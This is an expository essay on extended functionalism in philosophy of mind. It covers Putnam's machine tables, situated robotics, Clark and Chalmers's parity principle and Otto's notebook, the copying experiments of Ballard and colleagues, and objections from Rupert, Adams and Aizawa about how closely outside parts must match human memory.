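# Extended functionalism in embodied AI: whether cognitive systems reach beyond brain and skin

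## Functionalism, embodied robots and the question of where a mind ends

Extended functionalism is a position in the philosophy of mind that builds on functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role in a system, whatever the system is made of. Extended functionalists add that nothing in this view confines the system to the brain, or even to the body. A sheet of paper or a stretch of road might play part of such a role, and would then be part of a mind. The philosopher Andy Clark named the position in *Pressing the Flesh* (2008), and Michael Wheeler defended it at length in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (2010). Both draw on work in robotics on machines that owe much of their competence to their bodies and surroundings. Most of their critics accept what the robots do but reject the conclusion about minds.

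### Mental states as roles

Pain is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. The physical part or process that plays this role, presumably some kind of neural activity in humans, is the state's realizer (many authors say "vehicle"). A creature with silicon where humans have neurons would also be in pain if something in it played the same role.

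Hilary Putnam made the idea more precise in a 1967 paper, republished in 1975 as *The nature of mental states*. He treated an organism as a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine defined by a machine table. For every combination of a current state and a complete set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and each motor output. Suppose a toy animal has two states, A and B. In A, when it sees food, it eats with probability 0.9 and passes into B. In B, it ignores food and after a while returns to A. State A is something like hunger, and we can tell this from the table without knowing the animal's chemistry. Putnam hypothesized that pain is a state of this kind, belonging to the whole organism. He took the sense organs and motor organs as given, so the table covers what happens between them.

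Behaviourists had already tried to define mental states by what people are disposed to do, but no mental state leads to any particular behaviour by itself. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. A functional definition can account for this because it refers to other mental states as well as inputs and outputs. Most later functionalists dropped the machine table, whose states are total states of a system, and defined mental states together, by their places in a psychological theory.

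Putnam argued mainly against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. If pain is a particular physical-chemical state, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of that state, and any creature capable of it must be able to feel pain. The theory covers every mental state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, were shared by mammals and octopuses but had a different physical basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists, though he granted that the same physical state might have evolved independently in both groups, much as similar eyes did.

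Multiple realizability is the possibility that different physical arrangements can realize the same kind of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts the philosopher David Lewis's reply that brain-state theorists could accept this possibility by relativizing their claim, so that pain is one thing in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs. The entry also distinguishes the claim that silicon *could* realize a belief from the claim that beliefs in fact have more than one kind of realizer. Much of the dispute over extended minds depends on the second claim.

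Functionalism suited artificial intelligence well. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a suitably programmed computer could answer an interrogator so as to pass for a human being. His formulation already treats thoughts as states that lead from verbal inputs to further states and verbal outputs. One program runs on many kinds of hardware, which gave philosophers a working model of one role with many realizers. And if organization is what matters, a programmer can reproduce it without copying the neurons. Wheeler, in the lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition*, calls functionalism the traditional "house philosophy" of AI. It was also widely accepted among philosophers, as Ned Block conceded at the start of *Troubles with Functionalism*, a long attack on the view.

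### Robots that sense the world again

For decades, AI researchers mostly tried to reproduce the organization of a reasoner. Such a machine takes in data, builds an inner model of its surroundings, uses the model to plan its actions and sends commands to its motors. Wheeler's *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind* illustrates this design with a jigsaw puzzle example adapted from Clark. An imaginary player looks at the pieces, solves the whole puzzle in their head and then carries out the solution by hand. Real players pick pieces up, turn them round to see what might match and try them in the gap. Handling the pieces is part of how they solve the puzzle, because seeing whether a piece fits is easier than imagining it.

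*Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology roboticist Rodney Brooks, described mobile robots that ran without supervision in ordinary offices. Each robot was controlled by independent activity-producing parts that worked in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and acting. No central stage kept a model of the office up to date. A detailed inner model takes a lot of computation and becomes wrong as soon as somebody moves a chair, whereas a robot that senses the room again finds the chair in its new place. Brooks called this using the world as its own model, and in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) he made situatedness and embodiment the two cornerstones of the approach. The field became known as "situated robotics". Its practitioners avoid detailed inner models but, as Wheeler notes, not necessarily every form of representation.

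A 1998 experiment by Christian Scheier and Rolf Pfeifer, which Wheeler discusses, shows how a body can do work that a programmer might have given to computation. A robot had to stay close to large cylinders and avoid small ones. This is hard for standard learning algorithms because the difference lies in relations among sensor readings and does not show up in the raw data. One remedy is to have the controller recode the data until the pattern is visible. Scheier and Pfeifer instead evolved fairly simple neural networks to drive the robot, and found that most of the successful ones made it circle. Circling recoded the data without a separate internal step, by giving the sensor readings a regular rhythm that made the difference easy to learn.

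Situated robotics, then, led roboticists to explain competent behaviour by crediting bodies and surroundings with jobs that earlier theories had given to inner processing. That is not yet a claim about where minds are, because one can explain the circling robot's success by its circling and still locate whatever is mind-like about it in the network.

John Haugeland argued for going further in *Mind Embodied and Embedded*, an essay that circulated in the early 1990s. He drew on the systems analysis of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to explain how to divide a complex system into components. Components are relatively self-contained and meet at interfaces, where their interaction is simple and well defined. If two things interact densely and in no simple pattern, there is no good reason to treat them as separate components. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher illustrate this in *Cognitive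 Spread* with a university philosophy department. Its offices may be scattered over several buildings, but it is one unit because its members deal with each other constantly and send the dean only brief reports.

Haugeland applied this test first to the body. The nerves between brain and fingers carry heavy traffic with no simple, well-defined structure, so by this test they are not an interface between a rational mind and a physical body. The argument does not make everything under the skin part of the mind. Haugeland was "staking no claim to the liver or intestines", as the essay puts it in the 1998 collection *Having Thought*. But the argument does extend past the skin in some places. Haugeland's example is getting from Berkeley to San Jose by picking the right road, staying on it and getting off at the end. An inner map that guided the drive would count as part of the driver's intelligence.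 The road guides the driver instead, and the two interact just as closely, so Haugeland concludes that the road is also part of the ability. The essay ends by describing mind as "not incidentally but intimately embodied and intimately embedded in its world".

The bandwidth test is a good way to find units for explanation, but it is less clear that it identifies minds. Haugeland says in the same essay that which close interactions matter depends on what one is trying to understand. Someone explaining an ant's winding path across a beach may treat the ant and the beach as one unit, but it does not follow that the sand is part of what the ant uses to perceive or decide.

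### One multiplication, three readings

Most people can multiply 347 by 26 only with pen and paper. They work out 6 times 347 one digit at a time and write down 2,082. Then they work out 20 times 347, write 6,940 underneath and add the columns to get 9,022. Each step requires only simple arithmetic on small numbers. The paper stores the intermediate results, and the columns keep units under units and tens under tens. The example goes back to David Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986, and Wheeler uses it to separate three positions that all accept this description.

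On the orthodox reading, the thinking happens in the brain. Writing is output, reading is input, and the paper is a useful tool. Defenders of embedded cognition give the paper and the hand a larger role in explaining how the person got the answer, and may say that brains like ours could not have got it otherwise. For them the paper is still a tool, since outside things can help thought, and even be indispensable to it, without being part of it. Embedded theorists differ over the body. In 2010 Wheeler described them as likely to count the bodily activity itself as cognitive, but in the later lecture Wheeler described them as locating the actual thinking in the brain.

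Defenders of extended cognition say that the brain, the moving hand and the marked paper together form the thinking system, with each doing a different cognitive job. Extended cognition is the general claim that, in some actual cases, things outside the skin partly realize thought. The word "embedded" can mislead, because Haugeland used it for something much closer to this claim than to its rival.

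The embedded and extended readings differ over the kind of dependence involved. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher illustrate the difference with a game of chess, which depends on the board and pieces and may also depend on the pizza that keeps the players going. The dependence on the pizza is causal, because the pizza helps bring the game about, while the dependence on the board and pieces is constitutive, because the game consists of them. How badly one needs a thing does not settle which kind of dependence it is, since the pizza would not be part of the game even if the players would collapse without it. So, as Wheeler insists, someone's inability to finish the multiplication without paper does not prove that cognition is extended. Taking the paper away and watching performance drop will not decide the matter either, because both sides predict the drop.

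Adams and Maher draw a contrast that gives some support to the extended view. A mathematician who writes "2 + 2 = 4" knows the answer before writing it, and the writing only records it. In long multiplication, the positions of the written digits are part of how the person arrives at the answer, so the paper is more than a record. An embedded theorist can agree and reply that the digits guide the thinking from outside. Clark grants that the distinction itself is "by no means unproblematic" and works with a rough version of it. Wheeler, although a defender of extended cognition, says in the lecture that the embedded view deserves to be the default because hardly anyone disputes the causal dependence it asserts. The burden of proof then lies on whoever says that the paper is part of the thinking.

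### What a thought is about and where it happens

An older dispute about minds and their surroundings concerns a different question. In the 1970s Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that the content of a thought, what it is about, can depend on things outside the thinker. In Putnam's story, a distant planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. When a person on Earth and an exact double on Twin Earth both think "water is wet", their thoughts are about different liquids, although nothing inside them differs in any relevant way.

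Even if Putnam and Burge are right, it does not follow that the liquid is a realizer of the thought. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), the paper that set off the present debate, distinguishes outside factors by what they do at the time. If someone secretly moved the Earth person to Twin Earth, the person's existing beliefs would still be about water because of their history, and behaviour would stay the same, so the outside factor is passive. Changing a written digit halfway through a long multiplication, however, changes what the person writes next, which is why Clark and Chalmers call their own view active externalism. One can accept Putnam's conclusion about content while keeping every realizer inside the head, or place some realizers on paper without taking a stand on Twin Earth.

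### The parties

Clark and Wheeler argue for extended cognition on functionalist grounds. One of their main tools is Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, which holds that a process we would call cognitive inside the head is also cognitive outside it. In 2008 Clark also pointed out an easily missed disagreement among supporters of embodiment. Some theorists think the details of the human body permanently shape the human mind, while extended functionalists think the body matters for its role in the larger system, which something else might also fill.

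Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are internalists, who hold that everything that actually realizes cognition is inside the organism. Their view is compatible with much of functionalism, since they allow that other materials could in principle be organized to think but deny that anything except neurons does so in minds like ours. They also accuse their opponents of inferring that something partly constitutes cognition merely because it is causally connected to it. Robert Rupert, who favours embedded cognition, argues from experimental psychology that external "memories" behave too differently from internal ones to count as the same kind of thing.

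Enactivists object on different grounds. They hold that cognition consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, so many of them are as unsympathetic to internalism as Clark is. Sensorimotor enactivists, chiefly Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, think that to perceive is to use practical knowledge of how sensory stimulation changes as one moves. For autopoietic enactivists, among them Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, cognition is the activity by which a living, self-producing system makes sense of its surroundings in terms of what sustains or threatens it. Radical enactivists, led by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, argue that the basic forms of cognition are skilled engagements with the world that have no content, and so do not represent the world as being one way or another.

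These views challenge the question of where a mind ends. Thompson, in *What is Mind?*, compares the mind to the flight of a bird, which takes place in the relation between the whole animal and its environment, not inside the wings. On this view, a list of the parts that realize a mind is not much help. Hutto and Myin can agree with Clark that the surroundings matter to basic minds, but they deny that basic minds have any content for an inner or outer vehicle to carry.

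## How functionalism comes to allow minds that extend into the world

A functional definition that runs from sensory inputs to behavioural outputs seems to place the mind somewhere between the eyes and the hands. Wheeler traces this impression to the words "sensory" and "behavioural", which a functionalist can drop without giving up the central idea. Spelled out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A state is a mental state of a particular kind because of its causal relations to sensory inputs, behavioural outputs and other mental states.
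2. The pattern of relations is what makes the state mental. Sense organs and muscles come into the definition only as places where causes enter the system and effects leave it.
3. A functionalist can therefore speak more generally of inputs to a system, outputs from the system and other states of the system.
4. Nothing in this general wording puts the edge of the system at the skin.
5. So if a person and some outside object together formed a system whose states stood in the right relations, those states would be mental, and the object would be among their realizers.

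The change of wording deserves the most scrutiny. A conservative functionalist might say that Putnam was right to start from sense organs and motor organs, because it is organisms that perceive and act. Wheeler replies that functionalism was always a claim about a state's role in "the system of which it is a part", and that this leaves open which system that is. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but while it allows functionalists to draw the boundary further out, it doesn't yet give them a reason to do so.

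The definition can also take the form of a schema. Let T be a psychological theory about how states of *n* kinds interact with inputs I, with outputs O and with one another. Then:

> A system S is in mental state Mₖ if and only if S has states s₁, …, sₙ that satisfy T(s₁, …, sₙ; I, O), and S is currently in sₖ.

On the traditional reading, the input I is stimulation of the sense organs and the output O is bodily movement. Extended functionalists count whatever enters the system S as I and whatever leaves it as O, wherever the edge of S is.

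In the earlier multiplication of 347 by 26, let M be the state of holding the partial product 2,082. According to T, multiplying 347 by 6 produces M, M lasts while the person works out 6,940, and the two together lead to the answer, 9,022. In somebody who can do the sum in their head, a neural state plays this role. Somebody else might use paper and forget 2,082 as soon as they have written it down. The physical events are then the same wherever S ends, but the boundary determines whether anything in S plays the role of M. If S ends at the skin, the number leaves S as a movement of the pencil and comes back later as light on the retina, and nothing in S plays that role in between. If S includes the paper, the pencil marks play the role of M, I is the question, and O is the spoken answer.

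One could also use the schema to draw a narrower boundary. Herbert Simon suggested treating a person's memory as an external resource, which the "real" inner processes search much as they search the surroundings. Clark and Chalmers like that this treats memory and surroundings alike, but suspect that it would shrink the mind more than most people would accept. An extended functionalist therefore needs some reason to prefer the wider boundary.

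### Equal treatment for outer processes

Clark and Chalmers use the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps, to argue that minds can extend into the world. They imagine three players. One rotates a shape in imagination to see whether it will fit. Another can press a button that rotates the image on the screen. The third lives in the future and has a neural implant that does the rotation as fast as the computer would. Clark and Chalmers expect us to agree that the implant's rotation is just as cognitive as ordinary mental rotation. But the player with the button goes through the same computational steps as the player with the implant, except that some of them take place in the computer. Anyone who counts only the implant's rotation as cognitive needs a reason other than the computer's being outside the head, because that reason assumes the view in dispute.

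Real players do use the button like this. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not only to move it into position. They called such moves epistemic actions, meaning actions that change the world to make a mental task easier.

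Clark and Chalmers draw the parity principle from cases like these. According to this principle, a part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it functions as a process that we would accept without hesitation as part of a cognitive process if it went on in the head.

Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, argues that the parity thought experiment starts with an outside process and what it contributes to behaviour, rather than with how the brain does something. We then imagine something in the head making exactly that contribution, whether or not any human brain contains such a thing, and ask whether it would be cognitive. If it would, the outside process is cognitive too, because only the location has changed. On this reading, the outside process need not resemble anything in the brain. Clark calls the exercise a "veil of metabolic ignorance". Elsewhere Wheeler compares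 parity to equality before the law, where a court judges two citizens by the same law rather than by how closely one resembles the other.

The rule also implies that an outside process that is not cognitive would not become cognitive by moving into the head. Parity can therefore remove a prejudice about location, but it does not settle which processes are cognitive. Wheeler thinks that we need a mark of the cognitive for that, a criterion that does not refer to a part's location.

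Parity reasoning also assumes multiple realizability, the idea that different materials can support the same mental process. If thinking were essentially something neurons do, re-creating an outside process in neurons would change more than its location, and the judgment about the inner version would not carry over to the outer one. Functionalism is the best-known way to justify multiple realizability, and Vold's *The What And Where Of Mental States* reviews a disagreement about whether it is the only way. Chalmers thinks the argument requires a very weak functionalism, whereas Wheeler and Zoe Drayson think multiple realizability would be enough even if functionalism were false.

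Vold wants to do without both and rely only on the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in different places. Part of the evidence comes from ferrets whose visual pathways experimenters had rerouted to what would normally be the auditory cortex, where the animals could then process some visual stimuli. That is good evidence against tying a mental function to one spot in the brain. But the ferrets' vision only moved from one piece of cortex to another. Counting a notebook as part of a memory still seems to require that the same kind of mental state can occur in different materials as well as different places.

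### Otto's notebook and Inga's memory

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about belief, which an internalist might still insist is inside the head while granting that some *processing* takes place outside it. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. We would normally say that she believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say that he too had the belief before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

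They give four features of the case that make this plausible:

- Otto consults the notebook constantly, and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that past acceptance is required, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The other features would exclude a guidebook that Otto consulted once. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would fail on several counts for most people, though some files on a person's own computer might pass. They also allowed that another person could serve the same function as the notebook. For example, a newspaper had described how the basketball coach John Wooden, who was bad at names,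 relied on his wife to recognize people for him.

The obvious objections concern differences in access. Somebody could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto does not take the notebook into the shower, but we do not say that Inga loses her beliefs when she falls asleep. Otto's connection to his notebook is also slower and narrower than Inga's connection to her memory. Clark and Chalmers answer by imagining Otto's friend Lucy, whose biological memory is just as poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They hold that Lucy believes the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can get the address without a struggle. They also think it does not matter that Otto has to *see* his information. The robot in *The Terminator* recalls facts as text across its field of vision, and we still treat them as facts it already believed.

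One might think that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this explanation adds "one step too many". They argue that we explain Inga's walk by her desire to see the exhibition and her belief about the street, without adding a belief about her memory, and that we should explain Otto's walk just as simply. This is perhaps the weakest part of their case, because the extra step is sometimes needed. If Otto reaches into his coat, finds the pocket empty and turns back for home, his beliefs about the notebook explain why. They could answer that we also mention Inga's memory when it fails. Even so, Otto has beliefs about where his notebook is and how to look after it, while Inga needs no such beliefs about her memory.

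Clark and Chalmers add a twin to show that the notebook's contents matter. Twin Otto is just like Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and Clark and Chalmers say he believes the museum is there. On their account, two people can differ in belief without differing inside, as in Putnam's Twin Earth story, but here the difference also changes where they go.

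Clark and Chalmers say we *ought* to use the word "belief" in a way that covers Otto's case, because the wider category is more unified and more useful in explanation. They do not claim to be describing ordinary usage. Their argument is therefore partly a proposal about how to classify mental states, and a psychologist who finds the narrower category more useful has a reason to reject it.

### Looking instead of remembering

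Otto is fictional, but people with healthy memories also leave information where it is and look it up again. In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) measured how much people do this. They asked subjects to use a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen as quickly as possible. The screen had a model area with the pattern, a resource area with spare blocks, and a workspace for the copy. The researchers recorded where the subjects looked.

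Remembering two blocks at a time would have been easy, and would have taken four looks at the model. Some subjects looked as many as 18 times. Often they looked once before picking up a block, apparently to get its colour, and again before putting it down, apparently to get its position. Ballard and colleagues compared this sequence with those that called for more memory:

| Where the subject looked | Time per block | What the subject had to remember |
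|---|---|---|
| model, spare block, model, workspace | 3 seconds | neither colour nor position |
| spare block, model, workspace | 2.5 seconds | colour |
| model, spare block, workspace | 2 seconds | position |
| spare block, workspace | 1.5 seconds | colour and position |

All seven subjects used the slowest sequence most often, although they were told to hurry. Ballard and colleagues concluded that holding things in working memory, the short-term store for the task in hand, takes more effort than looking again. If so, making it harder to look should make people remember more. When the researchers moved the model and the copy 70 degrees apart, the average number of looks at the model fell from 1.3 per block to 1.0. It fell to 0.7 when all the blocks were the same colour and subjects could remember whole shapes. In *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, Pelz likewise describes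 people as balancing the effort of remembering against the effort of moving their eyes.

In a further experiment with three subjects, the computer changed the colour of a block in the model while the subject's eyes were moving towards it. When the subject was about to copy that block but had not yet picked up a spare, the change lengthened the time spent looking at the model by only about 50 milliseconds, as if the subject had kept no record of the colour from earlier looks. When the subject was already holding a spare of the original colour, the increase was 129 milliseconds. Even then, most subjects did not notice the change. They found a neighbouring block in the model that matched the one they were holding, and put theirs in the corresponding place. These results suggest that people keep in memory only what the current step requires.

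Ballard and colleagues compare shifting one's gaze to changing a pointer in a computer program. A pointer is a memory cell that contains the address of some other data. In their example, a video game has a penguin pursued by bees, and the program keeps a pointer called "the-bee-chasing-me". When another bee takes the lead, the program changes one address instead of copying all the new bee's properties into place. Similarly, a person who looks at a block makes its colour or position available for the next step, and looking elsewhere replaces that information. On this account, the visible scene works like the computer's memory. They call this kind of coding "deictic", which means pointing.

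Commentaries published with the article disputed how much follows from its findings. *Are multiple fixations necessarily deictic?* (1997) suggests that people may have looked so often because the task was unfamiliar. But the single-colour version was presumably no more familiar, and subjects looked about half as often, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. The commentary also points out that even a disembodied brain could use deictic strategies. *Deictic codes, embodiment of cognition, and the real world* (1997) doubts that the theory applies to cognition in general, because the experiments leave out meaning, purpose and learning. That objection fairly limits the theory as an account of thinking, but it does not affect the finding about copying.

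Clark calls this work "a clean example of an extended functional approach". Like other functionalists, Ballard and colleagues break an intelligent performance down into simpler operations, such as storing, fetching and comparing. But some of those operations are eye movements, and some of the information stays on the screen. On Clark's reading, the steps from input to output still define the process, but the whole person in front of the screen carries them out. The body's role is to connect the brain to the outside store. Clark also uses Ned Block's term "long-arm functionalism" for roles that reach out into the world.

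Clark takes the step from the experiment to extended functionalism. Ballard and colleagues say they aim to explain how the *brain* works in terms of its interactions with the rest of the body, and their results do not require the blocks to be part of anyone's mind. A defender of embedded cognition can accept every measurement and still say that the brain keeps consulting an external display.

### Computations that cross the skin

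The philosopher Robert Wilson had reached a similar position earlier by thinking about computation. *Wide Computationalism* (Wilson 1994) rejects the premise that the computations that explain thought all go on inside the individual, which many philosophers had used to argue that psychology is concerned only with what is inside. Which computation a system performs depends on its states and the rules by which one leads to another, and those states need not all be in one head. Gilbert Harman had defended a "wide functionalism" in 1988. Wilson applied this idea to computational psychology and argued that existing theories of animal navigation and human form perception already described wide systems.

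A car's odometer illustrates how a device can use a fact about the world without storing it. One design counts wheel turns and multiplies by the distance each turn covers, so it stores that distance. Another design advances by the right amount at every turn. It never represents the distance per turn, because its construction already fits the size of the wheel. Wilson calls the second arrangement exploitative representation. Clark extends the idea to people who leave explicit symbols in the world and fetch them when needed, such as Ada, an imaginary accountant who works from figures on a scratchpad. Because the figures stay on the paper, her brain doesn't need to keep a lasting record of each one.

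In wide computation, the schema's states s₁, …, sₙ are computational states, some of them outside the organism, and T is the program. There is still a choice about where to draw the system's boundary, since one can describe Ada and her scratchpad as a single computer or as a computer with a printer and a scanner.

### Outer parts that matter because they are different

In 1998 Gerard O'Brien objected that Otto's notebook, a list of sentences, is nothing like human memory. He thought the brain stores information more like a connectionist network, in the strengths of connections among many simple units. Such networks can generalize from old cases to new ones, and they keep working, somewhat less well, when damaged. A notebook does neither, so it is not functionally equivalent to human memory.

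Clark could have answered that parity doesn't require outer parts to resemble actual brains. According to Wheeler, in *Breaking the Waves*, he argued instead that the difference supports extension. Brains are good at completing patterns, and paper is good at keeping symbols in order for as long as we like, so together they can do things that neither can do alone. John Sutton built a second line of argument for extended cognition around this complementarity, on which outer parts need not copy "the formats, dynamics, or functions" of inner ones. Richard Menary adds that people have to learn to handle outer symbols according to rules, and that learning this changes what they can think.

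For example, William Bechtel described how a connectionist network that is good at recognizing patterns might carry out formal proofs by working on written symbols. The network need not contain any sentences with logical structure, because that structure is on the page. The page helps the network succeed because the two work differently.

Wheeler accepts all this but denies that it shows cognition is extended. An internalist can say that the thinking happens in the network and the symbols support it, and Bechtel seems to take that view. The more a complementarity theorist stresses the differences between the page and the brain, the more natural it becomes to treat the page as a tool. Wheeler also doesn't think it helps to combine complementarity with Clark's version of parity, which relies on common sense to judge what is cognitive, because according to common sense today, the mind is in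 the head. Complementarity and parity are at least compatible, since a notebook and a brain can both store information for later use but do so in very different ways.

Wheeler's verdict depends on treating internalism as the default. Wilson (2013), in *Ten questions concerning extended cognition*, instead puts the burden of proof on internalists, because they insist on one location for every cognitive system while their opponents allow several. For someone who agrees with Wilson, a good explanation that mentions both brain and page may be enough to show that cognition extends beyond the brain. But a good explanation can also mention tools that aren't parts of the cognitive system, so Wheeler seems right that complementarity needs further support.

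### From a possible case to an actual one

The argument from functionalism concludes only that an outside object would be part of a mind if it played the right role in the right kind of system. Mark Sprevak thinks functionalists must go further and accept that this already happens, but the argument alone does not supply an example. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa can accept the argument's conclusion and still conjecture that only neurons actually realize thought. They reason that a process as distinctive as cognition probably has equally distinctive processes underneath it. In the eye, for instance, the lens bends light much as a lens in a machine would, but the molecular processes special to vision begin at the retina.

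Wheeler answers with an example from biochemistry. Vertebrates and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol. The enzymes do the same job, but they have different structures, show no similarity in their sequences and use different chemical reactions. So a distinctive function can have more than one kind of realizer, which defeats the general principle. The example does not show that cognition is such a function, and the enzymes are in any case all inside animals.

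Wilson's example of a process that does cross the skin is the digestion of the giant water bug, which injects its prey with enzymes and then sucks up the liquefied result, so that much of its digestion takes place inside another animal. Biologists find this unremarkable. They agree that digestion is the extraction of nutrients by agents that the body produces or controls, and once they know what the bug does, they can say where its digestion happens. There is no equally settled account of thinking. Wilson believes that some human problem-solving extends beyond the body, but concedes that internalists have plenty of room to explain any particular case in their own way.

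## How closely an external part must match an internal one

Whether Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory depends on how fully one describes the job. Both store an address and supply it when their owner wants to see an exhibition. But Inga will probably forget an address she never uses, while the notebook will still contain it. If the description includes forgetting, the notebook doesn't do the same job.

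Functional grain is the amount of detail that a description of a causal role includes. In the functionalist's schema, the theory T contains that description. A coarse-grained theory of memory, T₁, might state only that experience leaves information in a system and that the information later guides action when it is relevant. A finer-grained theory, T₂, adds clauses C₁, …, Cₖ about how quickly the information fades, for example, or what makes it hard to learn:

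> T₂ = T₁ and C₁ and … and Cₖ

Because T₂ adds clauses to T₁, it can exclude systems that satisfy T₁ but cannot admit new ones. An extended functionalist can count the notebook as part of the cognitive system by leaving clauses out, and an internalist can exclude it by putting them back. Each side can therefore accuse the other of choosing the level of detail that gives the answer it wanted.

They also disagree about where T should come from. Common-sense functionalists take it from what ordinary people tacitly assume about beliefs, memories and desires, while psychofunctionalists take it from the best scientific psychology. Wadham points out in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* that Clark relies on the common-sense version. Rupert prefers the scientific version. Wheeler also wants a scientific theory, but not one that treats the details of human brains as the standard for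 everything else.

### Remarried couples and a cow with a ball

Rupert's argument, first published in 2004, draws on experiments in which people learn pairs of words. In one design, subjects learn a list of married couples until they can name each man's wife. The experimenter then tells them that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new pairs. This takes them significantly longer than learning the first list did, or than learning a list of entirely new names would. The old pairs interfere with the new ones, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. But someone who writes the pairs down can put the first list aside and read the right answer off the second at the first attempt.

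Another experiment concerns the generation effect, people's tendency to remember connections better if they made them up themselves. In 1969 Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower gave one group of subjects sentences that linked the words in each pair, such as a sentence about a cow chasing a ball, and had another group invent its own. When the experimenters later gave subjects the word "cow" and asked for its partner, the second group did significantly better. Rupert imagines repeating this with notebooks that subjects can consult during the test. A subject would turn to the page and find "ball" no matter who made up the sentence. Rupert concedes that the effect might appear in some notebook systems, for instance if subjects wrote in their own sentences, but thinks it would be an accident of the set-up. A subject could get rid of it by writing all the pairs on one page.

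Adams and Aizawa appeal to the primacy and recency effects. People recalling a list they have heard do best with the items at the beginning (primacy) and at the end (recency). Otto can retrieve the middle of a list from his notebook as readily as the ends, at least if, as Wadham notes, he files things neatly enough that new entries don't bury the old ones. Kahana, Diamond and Aka (2022), in *Laws of Human Memory*, propose both effects as potential laws, along with the effects of repetition, similarity and contiguity, and explain apparent exceptions as cases where the effects conflict.

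None of this shows that cognition outside the skull is impossible, as Adams and Aizawa (2001) grant in *The bounds of cognition*.

In *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, Rupert (2013) says that many readers missed the second half of the argument. Clark and Chalmers had recommended their wider notion of belief as closer to a natural kind, roughly a category that helps a successful science explain things. Rupert replies that notebooks don't have memory if we define it by the detailed patterns psychologists study, and that a definition loose enough to include notebooks is too broad to explain anything. The argument therefore requires only that no category both includes the notebook and is useful for explanation in psychology, not that everything cognitive closely resembles human memory.

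### Remembering without the generation effect

Wheeler answers the detailed half by imagining a person whose purely internal memory doesn't show the generation effect. This person still stores information and retrieves it selectively, as the situation requires. Psychologists would find the case fascinating and run experiments on it, but Wheeler cannot conceive of any of them concluding that the person has no memory. The generation effect is therefore not essential to memory, and its absence is no reason to exclude the notebook.

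Wheeler thinks the same holds for other abilities. Someone who predicts coin tosses without feeling that tails is "due" after a run of heads is still making predictions. But a mechanism that didn't store and retrieve information according to context wouldn't be memory, whether inside the head or outside it.

Clark makes the same kind of argument about the recency effect, imagining an alien that lacks it but is otherwise just like us. Whenever a critic names a difference between Otto and Inga, Clark describes a being that shares Otto's peculiarity but plainly has beliefs or memories. An early example was the Terminator, which, like Otto, has to see its information.

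Wadham uses a drumstick to show a gap in this method. Suppose somebody claims that a drumstick is a pen. If you object that it doesn't write, they answer that a pen without ink doesn't write either. If you object that it doesn't look like a pen, they describe an oddly shaped pen. Each missing feature may be inessential, but the drumstick is still not a pen, because it lacks too many of them at once. Frank Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell, the philosophers whose common-sense functionalism Clark adopts, themselves use pens to explain how mental terms work. No single typical feature is indispensable, but a thing must have enough of them.

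Wheeler's example is open to the same objection. The imagined person lacks one effect, whereas the notebook lacks the generation effect, negative transfer, primacy, recency and the ordinary curve of forgetting. We can therefore be confident that the person remembers and still be unsure whether the notebook counts as memory. Wadham's point means that a series of examples, each missing a single feature, can't establish that Otto has the belief about 53rd Street. It doesn't prove that he lacks the belief either, since nobody has said how many features are enough.

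### Rowlands's stalemate

Wheeler originally complained that Rupert's argument begs the question because it takes the detailed workings of human memory as the standard, which an extended functionalist has no reason to accept. Mark Rowlands, in a passage that Wheeler quotes, replies that the charge "seems to cut both ways". If Rupert assumes a "chauvinistic" functionalism, which restricts mental states to systems very like us, then Wheeler assumes a liberal one. Functionalists have argued over which is right almost since functionalism began. Rowlands concludes that the debate over the extended mind risks ending in stalemate.

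Wheeler needs a reason to prefer the liberal version, and that reason can't already assume extended cognition. The example of a person without the generation effect is meant to provide one, because that person's memory is entirely internal. If we agree that this person remembers, we already accept a generic notion of memory that covers people with and without the effect.

A critic could restore the stalemate by arguing that such a general notion of memory explains nothing, which is the other half of Rupert's dilemma. Wheeler answers that psychologists would study the unusual person *as* a case of memory. They would use the generic notion to choose experiments and comparisons, so it would be important to how they organize their explanations.

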